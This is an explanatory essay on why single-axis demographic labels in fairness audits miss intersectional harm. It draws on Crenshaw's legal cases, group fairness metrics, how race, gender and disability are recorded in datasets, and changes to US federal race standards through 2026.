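# Why fixed demographic labels miss intersectional harm in algorithmic fairness

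## Intersectionality and how algorithmic fairness is usually measured

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research and practice concerned with whether automated systems treat some groups worse than others. Banks, employers and courts use such systems to help decide on loans, jobs and criminal sentences, and a system built from past decisions can repeat the discrimination in those decisions. To check a system, an auditor usually sorts people by a demographic label, which is the value a dataset stores for a trait such as race, gender or disability, and compares how the groups fared. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) observed in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* that most methods in the field handle one trait at a time.

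A Black woman is counted in the figures for Black people and in the figures for women, and a system can treat Black women badly while both sets of figures look acceptable. Intersectionality is the view that racism, sexism, ableism (the disadvantage that society imposes on disabled people) and other systems of disadvantage act together and produce harms that none of them produces alone. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word in a law article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), to explain why American courts kept failing Black women who sued their employers. Her first example was a suit over layoffs at a car factory.

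### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

In the mid-1970s, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its assembly plant in St. Louis, Missouri. The company had cut its workforce during a recession by seniority, laying off the most recently hired workers first. The rule did not mention race or sex, but its effect depended on who had had the chance to build up seniority. According to Crenshaw, General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs. The plaintiffs argued that the company had first kept Black women out and was now penalizing them through the seniority rule for having been hired late.

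The company had employed women before 1964, but they were white. It had also employed Black men. Women at St. Louis worked in the cushion room, where staff made seats and upholstery. None of these women were Black.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), the plaintiffs sued as Black women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, forbids discrimination by race and by sex. District Judge Harris Wangelin found no earlier decision that made Black women "a special class to be protected from discrimination", and he thought that combining the two grounds would create a "super-remedy" beyond what the law's drafters intended. He therefore decided to examine the suit as a race claim, a sex claim or either, "but not a combination of both".

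Wangelin considered the sex and race parts of the claim separately. On sex, General Motors had supplied affidavits that it had employed women for years before 1964, and he concluded that the seniority rule could not be carrying forward any past discrimination against women. He also pointed to a Missouri law restricting women's work and to a 1973 settlement between the company and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over the hiring of women. On race, he accepted that the plaintiffs had stated a claim but dismissed it, leaving them free to bring it again. He suggested that they join *Mosley v. General Motors*, a race discrimination suit already under way, although their lawyers had objected that it concerned race alone. Crenshaw reports that the *Mosley* plaintiffs later won part of their case, but that the court never considered the seniority system. Neither suit therefore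 decided the complaint as the five women had brought it.

In 1977, an appeals court let the outcome on the layoffs stand for a different reason. By then, the Supreme Court had held that Title VII protects neutral seniority systems even where they prolong the effects of discrimination from before the Act. The women might well have lost on the layoffs even if the courts had accepted a claim combining race and sex, and the case became famous more for Wangelin's reasoning than for its result.

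The judge was understandably worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". If Black women are a class, then older Black women may be one, and disabled older Black women another, with no obvious place to stop. He also thought it wrong to give Black women greater standing than a Black man would have. Crenshaw replies that courts already accepted combined claims without noticing. A white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" cannot prove a pure race claim, because white women are unaffected, or a pure sex claim, because Black men are unaffected. He is complaining that he was treated badly as a white man. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining two grounds.

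### Crenshaw's argument

Crenshaw thought the judges had implicitly defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under these definitions, a Black woman is protected only as far as her experience matches one of those patterns. Crenshaw called this a single-axis framework.

Crenshaw traced the problem to a "but for" test of discrimination, in which a claimant shows that but for her sex, or but for her race, she would have done better. The test suits people with a single disadvantage. Without sexism, a well-off white woman would face no other disadvantage, but a Black woman might still face racism, so she often cannot show that one change would have put things right. Crenshaw pictured a basement in which people stand on each other's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom. The people upstairs open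 a hatch in the ceiling, and only those at the top of the pile can reach it.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman sued over promotions and asked to represent all the women at the company. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman. It then limited her to statistics about Black women, of whom there were very few. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held between 0 and 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory posts, while white men held at least 70 per cent. The court noted that promoting two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level, and it would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. In *Payne v. Travenol*, a suit against a pharmaceutical plant, the trial court found extensive racial discrimination but gave the remedy only to Black women, because it had decided that they could not represent Black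 men.

The three rulings seem inconsistent. In *DeGraffenreid* the court would not treat Black women as distinct from white women, while in the two later cases the courts treated them as too distinct to represent anyone else. Crenshaw recognized that objecting to both positions might seem contradictory, and she answered with the traffic analogy that gave intersectionality its name. A person standing in an intersection may be hit by a car from any of four directions, or by several cars together, and the skid marks do not always show which driver caused the injury. Similarly, a Black woman may suffer discrimination much as a white woman does, much as a Black man does, or from both practices combined. Sometimes she suffers it specifically as a Black woman, in a form that is not the sum of the other two. If a court requires her to identify which kind of discrimination caused the harm before it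 grants relief, some of these harms will go without a remedy.

Crenshaw called her review of the cases cursory, and she noted that other courts, including a federal appeals court in *Jefferies* (1980), had held that Title VII does protect Black women. Her article establishes a pattern of reasoning with clear examples, but it does not show how common that reasoning was in American courts.

The idea of intersectionality is older than the word. The *Combahee River Collective Statement* (Smith, Smith and Frazier, 1977), written on behalf of a Black feminist group formed in Boston in 1974, opposed racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression and held that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking". Mirsch and colleagues complain that later writers use Crenshaw's name as a brand and forget the activists who came before her.

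### How a group fairness test works

Fairness researchers instead approached unequal treatment through statistics. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) describes group fairness as equality of some statistical measure between protected and unprotected groups.

An auditor starts with a model, here meaning a program that takes data about a person and returns a score or decision. She chooses a protected attribute, which is a trait, such as race or sex, for which the law forbids unequal treatment or the audit tests for it. She groups people by their label for that attribute in the dataset, calculates a rate for each group, and compares the rates. The comparison depends heavily on which outcomes she counts and which people she includes in the denominator.

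The simplest choice is to count favourable outcomes and divide by everyone in the group. Statistical parity, which some researchers call demographic parity, holds when the groups come out about equal:

P(favourable outcome | group A) ≈ P(favourable outcome | group B)

The vertical bar means "given membership of". If a lender's model approves 60 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, both rates are 30 per cent and the model passes. The formula does not depend on whether the applicants could repay.

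Some auditors care more about mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but are, where "positive" means only that the model raised its flag, however bad that is for the person:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people who should not be flagged

Parity holds when this rate is about the same in each group. Suppose a court uses a model to predict who will commit another crime. Among defendants who never do, it marks 40 out of 100 Black people as high risk and 20 out of 100 white people, so it fails the parity test. Kong recounts that in 2016 ProPublica journalists reported a similar gap, about two to one, for COMPAS, a prediction tool widely used in American courtrooms. She traces the disparity in its scores to disparities elsewhere in American society, such as the disproportionate policing and imprisonment of Black people.

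A model can satisfy statistical parity and still have unequal false positive rates. Suppose it flags 30 out of 100 people in each of two groups as likely to reoffend, so it meets the first test. In one group, only those 30 reoffend, so the model has wrongly flagged nobody. In the other, only 10 people reoffend, so at least 20 of the 90 who do not reoffend were flagged, a false positive rate of at least 22 per cent. An auditor therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision at hand.

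American employment practice supplies a third measure, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disproportionately screens out one group. For example, if an employer picks 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 50 and 30 per cent. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

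The measure tolerates some inequality, since rates of 50 and 40 per cent differ by ten points but exactly meet its threshold of 0.8. Because it is a ratio, it also does not reflect the size of the rates, so 5 and 3 per cent give the same 0.6 as 50 and 30 per cent. A low ratio does not settle a lawsuit. Under the law that Crenshaw described, an employer could answer the statistics by showing that the business needed the practice, and the worker could then try to show that a less discriminatory practice would have met that need.

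Selection rates also miss people who do not apply because they expect discrimination. The rate divides hires by applicants, and these people are counted in neither number. In the General Motors case, the plaintiffs told the court that they had not applied to the plant earlier because they knew it would discriminate against them. Wangelin dismissed this as too vague to support a claim.

None of the formulas specifies which groups to compare. A single-axis audit compares groups on one protected attribute at a time, such as men with women and then Black people with white people. The resulting rates are marginal, meaning that the rate for women is an average over all the women in the data, whatever their race, age or disability.

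### From the court to the audit

Mirsch and colleagues see the same reasoning in single-axis fairness methods as in the rulings that Crenshaw criticised, and the General Motors case supports their view. Before 1964, the company hired white women and Black men but no Black women. A table of hires by sex would show some women, and a table by race would show some Black people, but neither would show that Black women were missing. Wangelin saw that the company had hired women and ruled out sex discrimination. An auditor who checks one attribute at a time also relies on group averages, so a model can pass on each attribute while failing badly on a combination of them, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering.

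This analogy breaks down in several places. Wangelin knew that the plaintiffs were complaining as Black women, because they had told him so, and he held that the law gave them no claim on that basis, whereas an auditor who checks one attribute at a time may never learn that there is a problem. She also has more freedom than he did. If the dataset holds both labels, she can quickly combine them to get a separate rate for Black women, while the plaintiffs needed a judge to read a statute differently. The audit is also stricter in one respect. Wangelin asked only whether General Motors had employed women at all, but even a crude test of statistical parity would have compared their hiring rate with men's, and the company might have failed it.

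Judge Wangelin's concern about permutations also applies to algorithmic audits. As Kong points out, *n* attributes with two values each give 2ⁿ combinations, so sex, race and citizenship give eight groups and ten such attributes give 1,024. Wangelin took this as a reason to doubt that Congress had meant to protect every combination. For an auditor, the problem is that most of the groups will be tiny, and *Moore* had already shown that a claim based on a handful of people can fail.

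The errors in the General Motors tables are all statistical errors caused by averaging, and a finer count can partly fix them. Adding a line for Black women shows the zero. But Crenshaw wrote that including Black women in an analytical structure that others had already built would not solve the problem, and Kong makes a similar argument against fairness researchers. Kong argues that Black women are oppressed because they live their identities within a structure of racism and sexism, not because they have two attributes. A table of attributes does not record that structure.

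That second failure is conceptual and starts with the label itself. A dataset records "Black" and "female" as fixed facts about a person, but much of what those words mean for her depends on where she is and how other people treat her. Mirsch and colleagues cite a scholar named Abdellatif, who recalled that in religious settings in Egypt, her gender had mattered most, while in the United Kingdom, race and precarity together shaped her experience. Her recollection illustrates what a label leaves out, though it cannot show how common such shifts are. A dataset could record the same race and gender for her in both countries, and an auditor who crossed the two labels would put her in the same subgroup each time.

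## How race and gender become fixed values in a dataset

Before an auditor can combine two labels, somebody has to enter them in the dataset. Researchers call this operationalising, which means turning a social idea such as race into something that can be recorded and counted. Suppose Nadia, an American woman with a Black mother and an Egyptian father, applies for a mortgage. In the audit of the lender's model, she is one row with "Black" in one column and "female" in the next. By then, different people have written the list of categories, picked hers, and decided whether she may have more than one, whether the entry can change, and which categories to merge so that each group is large enough to compare.

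### Who writes the list

Many American datasets take their racial categories from the federal government. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, issued a common set of categories as Directive No. 15. It did so largely because agencies needed comparable data to enforce new civil rights laws. The categories soon spread to companies, schools and charities.

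The state had been sorting people by race for much longer, and for other purposes. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) starts with the first US census in 1790, which counted free white people separately from "all other free persons" and slaves. A law of the same year opened naturalization only to free white people, so courts had to decide who was white. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it accepted that Bhagat Singh Thind, a Punjabi, was Caucasian but still refused him citizenship because he was not white. Census officials were also inconsistent. They used a "mulatto" category in 1870 and 1880, added "quadroon" in 1890, and by 1930 had adopted the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry made a person "Negro".

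Benthall and Haynes conclude that these categories began as ranks, and that civil rights law later adopted them to undo the ranking. On their view, "Black" describes the position that American institutions have assigned to Nadia based on her physical features, not the features themselves. A system designer therefore faces a dilemma. If the system ignores race, it learns from an unequal society and repeats its inequalities. But if it uses racial labels, even to make the results fairer, it treats the ranks as natural facts about people.

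The history supports their account of where the categories came from. Their claim that even fair use of the labels entrenches the ranking is theoretical, and they do not measure the effect. The claim also has to be weighed against civil rights agencies' use of these labels to find discrimination.

### Who assigns the value

Until the middle of the twentieth century, census interviewers decided what race a person was. From 1960, people answered for themselves. As Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, the Census Bureau kept publishing figures for race, but the figures now measured how people described themselves rather than how a stranger saw them.

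Strangers still assign many demographic labels. Under the current federal standard (OMB, 2024), agencies should let people report their own race wherever possible. Otherwise, a relative may answer, a clerk may copy the value from an older record, or an observer may use "their best judgement". The observer's answer is an ascribed identity, the group that other people or systems take someone to belong to, and it may differ from what the person would have said. In the table, it looks the same as a self-reported answer.

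In the best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness, ProPublica used racial labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, to compare Black and white defendants scored by COMPAS. The office's list resembled the census list, except that it treated Hispanic as a race and had no category for Pacific Islanders. Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the office had classified people, and he did not know. They also cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who found in her work on Wisconsin prisons that one person's race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

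Without a record of how race was labeled, a reader cannot tell whether the gap in COMPAS scores is between people who call themselves Black and white or between people whom deputies took for Black and white. The gap is real in either case. If deputies assigned the labels by sight, the labels may even be better than self-description for studying unequal treatment, since an officer who treats Black people differently acts on what he sees.

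Hanna and colleagues argue that race is closer to a relation between people and institutions than to a fixed attribute like a date of birth, which is how they say fairness researchers treat it. They add that "race" in a dataset can stand for several measurements. Drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, they separate how a person describes her race in her own words, which box she ticks, what race others take her to be, what she believes others take her to be, and physical features such as skin colour.

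Different measures of race could easily give different answers for Nadia. She may describe herself as Black and Egyptian but tick only "Black" on a form. A police officer who sees her in the street may think she is Black, while a letting agent who knows only her surname and her voice on the phone may think she is Arab. A researcher studying street stops would want the officer's impression, one studying housing discrimination would want the agent's, and one studying how people vote would do better to ask Nadia. Hanna and colleagues warn that a measure that does not match the process under study can understate or misdescribe a disparity.

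They also object that the formulas treat groups as interchangeable. The formula for statistical parity stays the same if a researcher swaps Black and white people, and it has no term for the asymmetrical history that made race worth auditing.

Some of the evidence that Hanna and colleagues cite suggests that a crude label can still track a great deal of disadvantage. The sociologists Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race as predictors of inequality in the United States. The results differed by measure, as Hanna and colleagues would expect, but a plain five-category question about self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives.

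A model may also assign the value. Facebook did not ask users for their race, but it worked out an "ethnic affinity" from the pages they engaged with and let advertisers select African American, Hispanic or Asian American users. ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to exclude these groups from housing advertisements, which is illegal. Facebook's representatives replied that affinity was not race, though this distinction made little difference to the people who never saw the advertisements.

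Auditors also sometimes guess demographic labels when a company has never collected them. Supporters argue that a company cannot address disparities it cannot measure, while sceptics point to the errors and object to the categories themselves. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues brought data to this debate by studying inferred race with a dataset in which users had reported their own race.

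### How many values, and whether they can change

In this table, Nadia's recorded race depends on which official form is used, even though her parents and how she sees herself are the same in every row.

| Form | Who decides | Nadia's recorded race |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 census | Interviewer | Negro |
| 1977 federal standard | Nadia, with one choice | Black or White |
| 1997 federal standard | Nadia, with several choices | Black and White |
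| 2024 federal standard | Nadia, with several choices | Black and Middle Eastern or North African |

The early standards classed people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as White, so Nadia's Egyptian father was White for federal purposes. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders in two, let people choose more than one race for the first time, and kept a separate question on whether they were Hispanic. The 2024 revision combined the two questions into one with seven categories, which list Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African alongside Black and White. Respondents may select as many as apply. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide, *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025), reproduces the old and new forms side by side.

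The Census Bureau had tested the new category in 2015 on a sample of 1.2 million housing units, and groups responded to it differently. Among Armenian respondents, 90.8 per cent chose White when the form had no Middle Eastern or North African option, compared with 79.0 per cent when it did, and 12.6 per cent chose the new category. Some members of the public had urged OMB to count Somalis as Middle Eastern or North African, but none of the Somali respondents in the test chose that category, and about 94 per cent chose Black. The groups in a dataset therefore depend partly on the options a form offers, but people don't always choose the option that officials expect.

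People who are allowed to choose several boxes do not always do so. Some commenters feared that if a single question replaced separate ones, many Afro-Latinos would choose only "Hispanic or Latino" and drop out of the figures for Black people. In interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants did choose only that box, although they had selected both categories when they were recruited. The large 2015 test, however, found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. That test is the better guide to the total, while the interviews are more useful for seeing how imprecisely a ticked box can describe someone who has to choose quickly.

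After Nadia ticks two boxes, an analyst has to decide where to count her. OMB suggests three methods. The first counts her among everyone who chose Black and again among everyone who chose Middle Eastern or North African, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The second gives her exact combination its own row. The third puts her in a "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group with everyone else who ticked more than one box. OMB warns that this method can hide more than half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, and asks agencies to use it only alongside another.

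How an analyst counts applicants who tick more than one race can determine whether a lender passes an audit. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants who ticked only Black. It also approves 4 of the 20 applicants who, like Nadia, ticked Black and Middle Eastern or North African. If the analyst counts only the first 100 as Black, their approval rate is 50 per cent and the impact ratio is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If she counts everyone who ticked Black, the approval rate is 54 out of 120, or 45 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.75, which fails, even though the lender's decisions are the same.

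Most datasets then keep the value recorded at entry, although people's answers can change. Saperstein and Penner, sociologists whose work both Hanna and Benthall discuss, found that Americans who had been in prison or unemployed were more likely to describe themselves later as Black, and that people whose position improved were more likely to describe themselves as white. If they are right, race is partly a result of the disadvantage that researchers use it to explain. Benthall and Haynes note that critics attribute the changes to measurement error. They also cite a similar finding from Hungary, where people of mixed descent more often identify as Roma when in economic hardship. They recommend that datasets store who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances, and this advice holds under either explanation.

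### The federal standard in late 2026

The 2024 standard is formally in force. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that its provisions "continue to be in effect" and gave agencies six more months, until September 2029, to bring existing surveys and forms into compliance. In December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report that the Trump administration was reviewing the changes and might not use them. OMB (2026) then postponed the deadline for agencies' action plans by a year, to March 2027, but did not change the other deadlines.

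The Census Bureau had planned to adopt the 2024 categories in 2027 for the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households. In May 2026, it announced in a supplement to a federal notice that it would use the 1997 standards instead, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). Nadia would therefore be recorded as Black and White in that survey, but as Black and Middle Eastern or North African on a new federal form that follows the 2024 rules.

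The census may soon stop asking about race under a plan that Wang (2026) reported on in September in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. AP's *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026) also covered the plan. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race*, written while the plan was still a proposal, argued that it would damage the rights and funding of Native Americans.

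The political case against the categories partly resembles the academic one. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current OMB director, Russell Vought, called the 2024 standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and argued that finer categories generate more grievances. Benthall and Haynes also worry that official labels harden racial divisions, but they think a system blind to race will reproduce racial inequality. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring race, but more carefully. The Federation of American Scientists raises a more immediate concern in *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), that without these data health officials will have less information with which to improve people's health.

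### What annotators see in a face

Image datasets usually get their racial labels from annotators, who look at a photograph and choose a category for a person they have never met. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 image databases used to build or test facial analysis software. Most of the databases had no source for their definitions of race or gender, and their creators rarely described how annotators chose labels. Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that the creators had treated race and gender as obvious facts about a face.

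If race were obvious from a face, different datasets would label it the same way. Khan and Fu (2021) tested this in *One Label, One Billion Faces* with four datasets made for fairness research: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four had labels for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian faces, or close equivalents. These four categories have no clear place for the hundreds of millions of people who live in the Middle East and North Africa.

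Khan and Fu could not question the annotators, so they trained four classifiers, programs that learn to sort images from labelled examples. Each learned from 80 per cent of the faces in one dataset, so that it would pick up the habits of that dataset's annotators. They then showed all four classifiers the same faces. The BFW classifier matched the annotators' labels for 90 per cent of the faces held back from its own dataset, but averaged only 72 per cent on the other three datasets. The FairFace classifier fell much less, from 86 to 81 per cent. The datasets therefore share a core idea of each race but disagree about borderline faces.

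There was a duller explanation to rule out. A classifier might fail on another dataset merely because it had never met similar faces. BFW, for example, has 20,000 images of only 800 people. Khan and Fu therefore split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

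A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On FairFace faces, kappa averaged 0.60 among classifiers trained on different thirds of the same dataset and 0.55 among classifiers trained on four different full datasets. The pattern was similar for the other sets of faces, although the classifiers trained on parts of LAOFIW agreed less. Khan and Fu infer that annotators in different projects followed different rules. The differences are only 3 to 9 per cent, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

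In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the classifiers agreed about some people in nearly every picture and repeatedly disagreed about others. Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (average kappa 0.78) and lowest for faces labelled White (0.62).

Khan and Fu suspect that classifiers agree so often on "Black" because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, rather than because it is the soundest of the four labels. To check, they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed well about Gambians (kappa 0.89) but much less about Ethiopians (0.58). They were nearly unanimous about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) and divided about Filipinos (0.47), Sardinians (0.49) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Each group had between 27 and 49 photographs, so the exact figures could shift with a larger sample, but the contrasts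 are wide and fit the idea that annotators recognise a stereotype and improvise when a face doesn't match it.

Two companies could therefore both report equal accuracy for "Black faces" in an audit, even though they tested different sets of people. An Ethiopian woman might count as Black in one test but not in the other.

### How fairness researchers choose and merge categories

Most fairness researchers use labels that someone else collected, and then reshape them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers that mentioned race, all published between 2018 and 2020 by FAccT, a leading fairness conference. Only 24 used specific racial categories, and those 24 used 14 different schemes. Eleven compared Black people with white people and left out everyone else. Others divided people into white and non-white,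 or Black and non-Black. None used the exact categories of the US census.

Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their choice. In some of these, researchers defined groups to fit the limits of their method or data. One team's algorithms needed a protected attribute with two values, so the team coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Another merged small groups to make its statistics more robust. A third had no demographic data and used the first two-valued column in its dataset as a stand-in.

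Only three of the 24 papers reported how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them in "other", and one removed them from the analysis. In the comparisons of Black and white people, a reader generally cannot tell whether someone like Nadia was counted as Black, as white, twice or not at all. In a summary of the study, Abdu (2023) illustrates the stakes by describing an attempt by the state of Louisiana to weaken Black voters by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

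The papers' vocabulary made these choices easy to miss. Twelve papers that formalised race left the categories abstract, for the algorithm's users to fill in. Many used the term "sensitive attribute", which comes from privacy research, without saying what made the attribute sensitive. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) observe that such terms usually just refer to the dataset variables for which researchers calculate a fairness metric.

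Abdu and colleagues object that authors seldom explain their choice of groups. They accept that a study of policing in Florida and a study of hiring in Brazil may need different groups, and that this variation can be a sign of care. Their sample covers one conference in its first years, and a single researcher coded all the papers, so we cannot assume the findings hold for the whole field. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little attention to why researchers choose their categories, and even less to how a category's meaning shifts between datasets.

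### Gender as a two-way choice

Nadia's other label, gender, gets less discussion because there seem to be only two options. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined the assumptions in 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person from a photograph or video. About 95 per cent of the papers treated gender as having two values, 72 per cent as unchangeable, and 60 per cent as something that can be read from the body.

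Together, these assumptions leave no room for transgender people. If the software labels a trans woman "male", she cannot correct it, because the designers let the model decide and assumed that her body determines her gender. A nonbinary person, who is neither a man nor a woman, will always get a wrong label because the list contains no right one. Keyes counted assumptions in papers and did not measure how often deployed systems make these mistakes, but better accuracy would not help people whom the categories exclude.

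An auditor can easily miss gender misclassification if the annotators who labelled the test photographs went by appearance and the software does too. Both may misclassify a trans woman in the same way, and the audit would record the software's answer as correct. Adding a third gender value would help only if somebody also asked people which value applied to them. New Hampshire Public Radio, however, described a push by the Trump administration to stop producing federal data that could protect transgender people's rights.

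In *Design Justice* (2020), the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock describes what such a label can do to a person. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, transgender and feminine in appearance, went through security at the Detroit airport in 2017. To run the body scanner, a Transportation Security Administration officer had to look at each passenger and press a button for male or female. The software then compared the passenger's body with a statistical model for that sex, and the screen marked any area that differed enough as a possible threat.

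The scanner would have flagged Costanza-Chock whichever button the officer pressed, at the groin for "female" and at the chest for "male". An alert led to a search by hand, and the staff then had to decide the passenger's gender again to choose who would do the search. The scan involved all the decisions in Nadia's mortgage record, made within a few seconds. The designers had written a list of two options, and an officer chose from it by sight while the passenger had no say.

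Costanza-Chock, a US citizen who was then teaching at MIT, expected to get through after an unpleasant delay. Officers might treat a trans passenger who was also an immigrant or a person of colour much worse after the same alert. A record of alerts by gender would not show this difference. One person's account cannot establish how often this happens, but the fault follows from the design and would have affected any passenger whose body matched neither model. In 2022 the agency announced that it would replace the software with a version that does not need the button.

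Disability labels are also affected when the list lacks the right value or an observer chooses the value, and they have difficulties of their own.

### The case for keeping the categories stable

Defenders of fixed categories can answer that comparison depends on them. To tell whether a gap in lending has narrowed since 1990, an analyst needs data on the same groups at both dates. Comparability across federal datasets has been a goal of OMB's standard since 1977, and OMB describes the categories in it as social and political constructs, not biological ones. On this view, a crude label can still be useful if it is defined the same way each time.

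When a category changes, figures from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. If Egyptian and Lebanese Americans move out of "White", the number of white people falls, and the measured gap between white people and others may shrink, although nobody's life has changed. It can take years to build up data in the new categories. *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) gave a timetable, which the Census Bureau has since dropped, for publishing the first annual figures in the new categories in September 2028. The five-year figures, which pool several surveys to produce reliable data on small groups, would not have used only the new categories until December 2032.

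Hanna and colleagues rejected a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to replace racial labels with groups inferred from patterns of segregation. They argued that race is a social construction but "still has power". People discriminate by race, so researchers have to record it.

The argument from comparison is weaker when people change how they use a fixed category. In the 2020 census, which kept the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, 43.5 per cent of those who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million people, gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". A trend in the recorded racial make-up of Hispanic Americans would partly reflect their growing reluctance to use the listed race categories.

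Finer categories also interfere less with comparison than coarse ones. An analyst with data in the 2024 categories can add the Middle Eastern or North African group back to the White group and come close to the old total, though not match it exactly, because people such as Nadia tick several boxes and a new option changes some answers. She cannot separate the two groups in data that use the 1997 categories, because a tick for "White" does not distinguish an Egyptian from a Norwegian. Researchers who want to know how many Middle Eastern or North African people there are have to estimate from other questions. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, used ancestry, race and language to estimate 3.1 to 5.2 million people for 2024, depending on which answers counted.

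## Why disability does not fit a yes-or-no label

Datasets usually record disability as a single yes or no. Suppose Nadia also has multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system whose symptoms often flare up for weeks and then fade. On most days she works without difficulty, but on bad days she can't climb stairs and is exhausted by noon. Whether her row should be marked "yes" depends on how the column's designer defines disability.

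### The medical and social models

The medical model places disability in the body. A person is disabled if she has an impairment, such as damaged nerves or a missing limb, and a doctor can usually determine whether she does. On this view, Nadia has been disabled since her diagnosis, in every building and on every day.

The social model, which the British sociologist Mike Oliver helped to develop, distinguishes impairment from disability. According to *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), an impairment results in disability when social or physical conditions do not accommodate it. Nadia is therefore disabled in an office with fixed hours and no lift. With the same disease, she may not be disabled at an employer that has a lift and flexible hours.

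The two models can also disagree in the opposite direction. A doctor may find that a man with facial burn scars has no functional deficit. If employers turn him away because of his scars, the social model still counts him as disabled.

The United Nations disability convention describes disability as the result of an interaction between people's impairments and the barriers around them. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, adopts this definition and concludes that disability is not "a simple variable with a small number of discrete values". A table with one row per person is therefore poorly suited to recording disability, which depends on both the person and their surroundings, because such a table usually describes only the person.

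### How the count changes with the question

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) forbids disability discrimination in employment and public services. Its main test is whether a condition "substantially limits" a major life activity. Large American employers use the same wording on forms that invite applicants to disclose a disability. The version in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) comes from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon. Its examples include blindness, diabetes, depression, past cancer and multiple sclerosis. It covers anyone who has or has ever had such a condition, so Nadia could tick "yes" even in a good month. The Act also protects people whom an employer merely regards as impaired, so protection can depend on ascribed identity as well as actual impairment.

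Survey questions about disability are usually narrower. The Washington Group, an international body of statisticians set up under the United Nations, wrote six census questions about difficulty with seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. Each has four possible answers, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do it at all". The group recommends counting a person as disabled if she reports at least "a lot of difficulty" with one or more of the six. Nadia might report "some difficulty" with steps in a good month and "a lot" during a relapse, so her label would depend on the month of the interview. Someone with well-controlled diabetes might report no difficulty, although the job form lists diabetes as a disability.

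The threshold matters as much as the questions. The Washington Group's *Analytic Guidelines* (2017) apply four rules to the same 16,777 people, who had answered the questions in an American health survey.

| Rule for counting someone as disabled | People counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least "some difficulty" with one activity | 7,511 | 44.8% |
| At least "some difficulty" with two, or "a lot" with one | 4,070 | 24.3% |
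| At least "a lot of difficulty" with one (recommended) | 1,872 | 11.2% |
| "Cannot do at all" for one activity | 465 | 2.8% |

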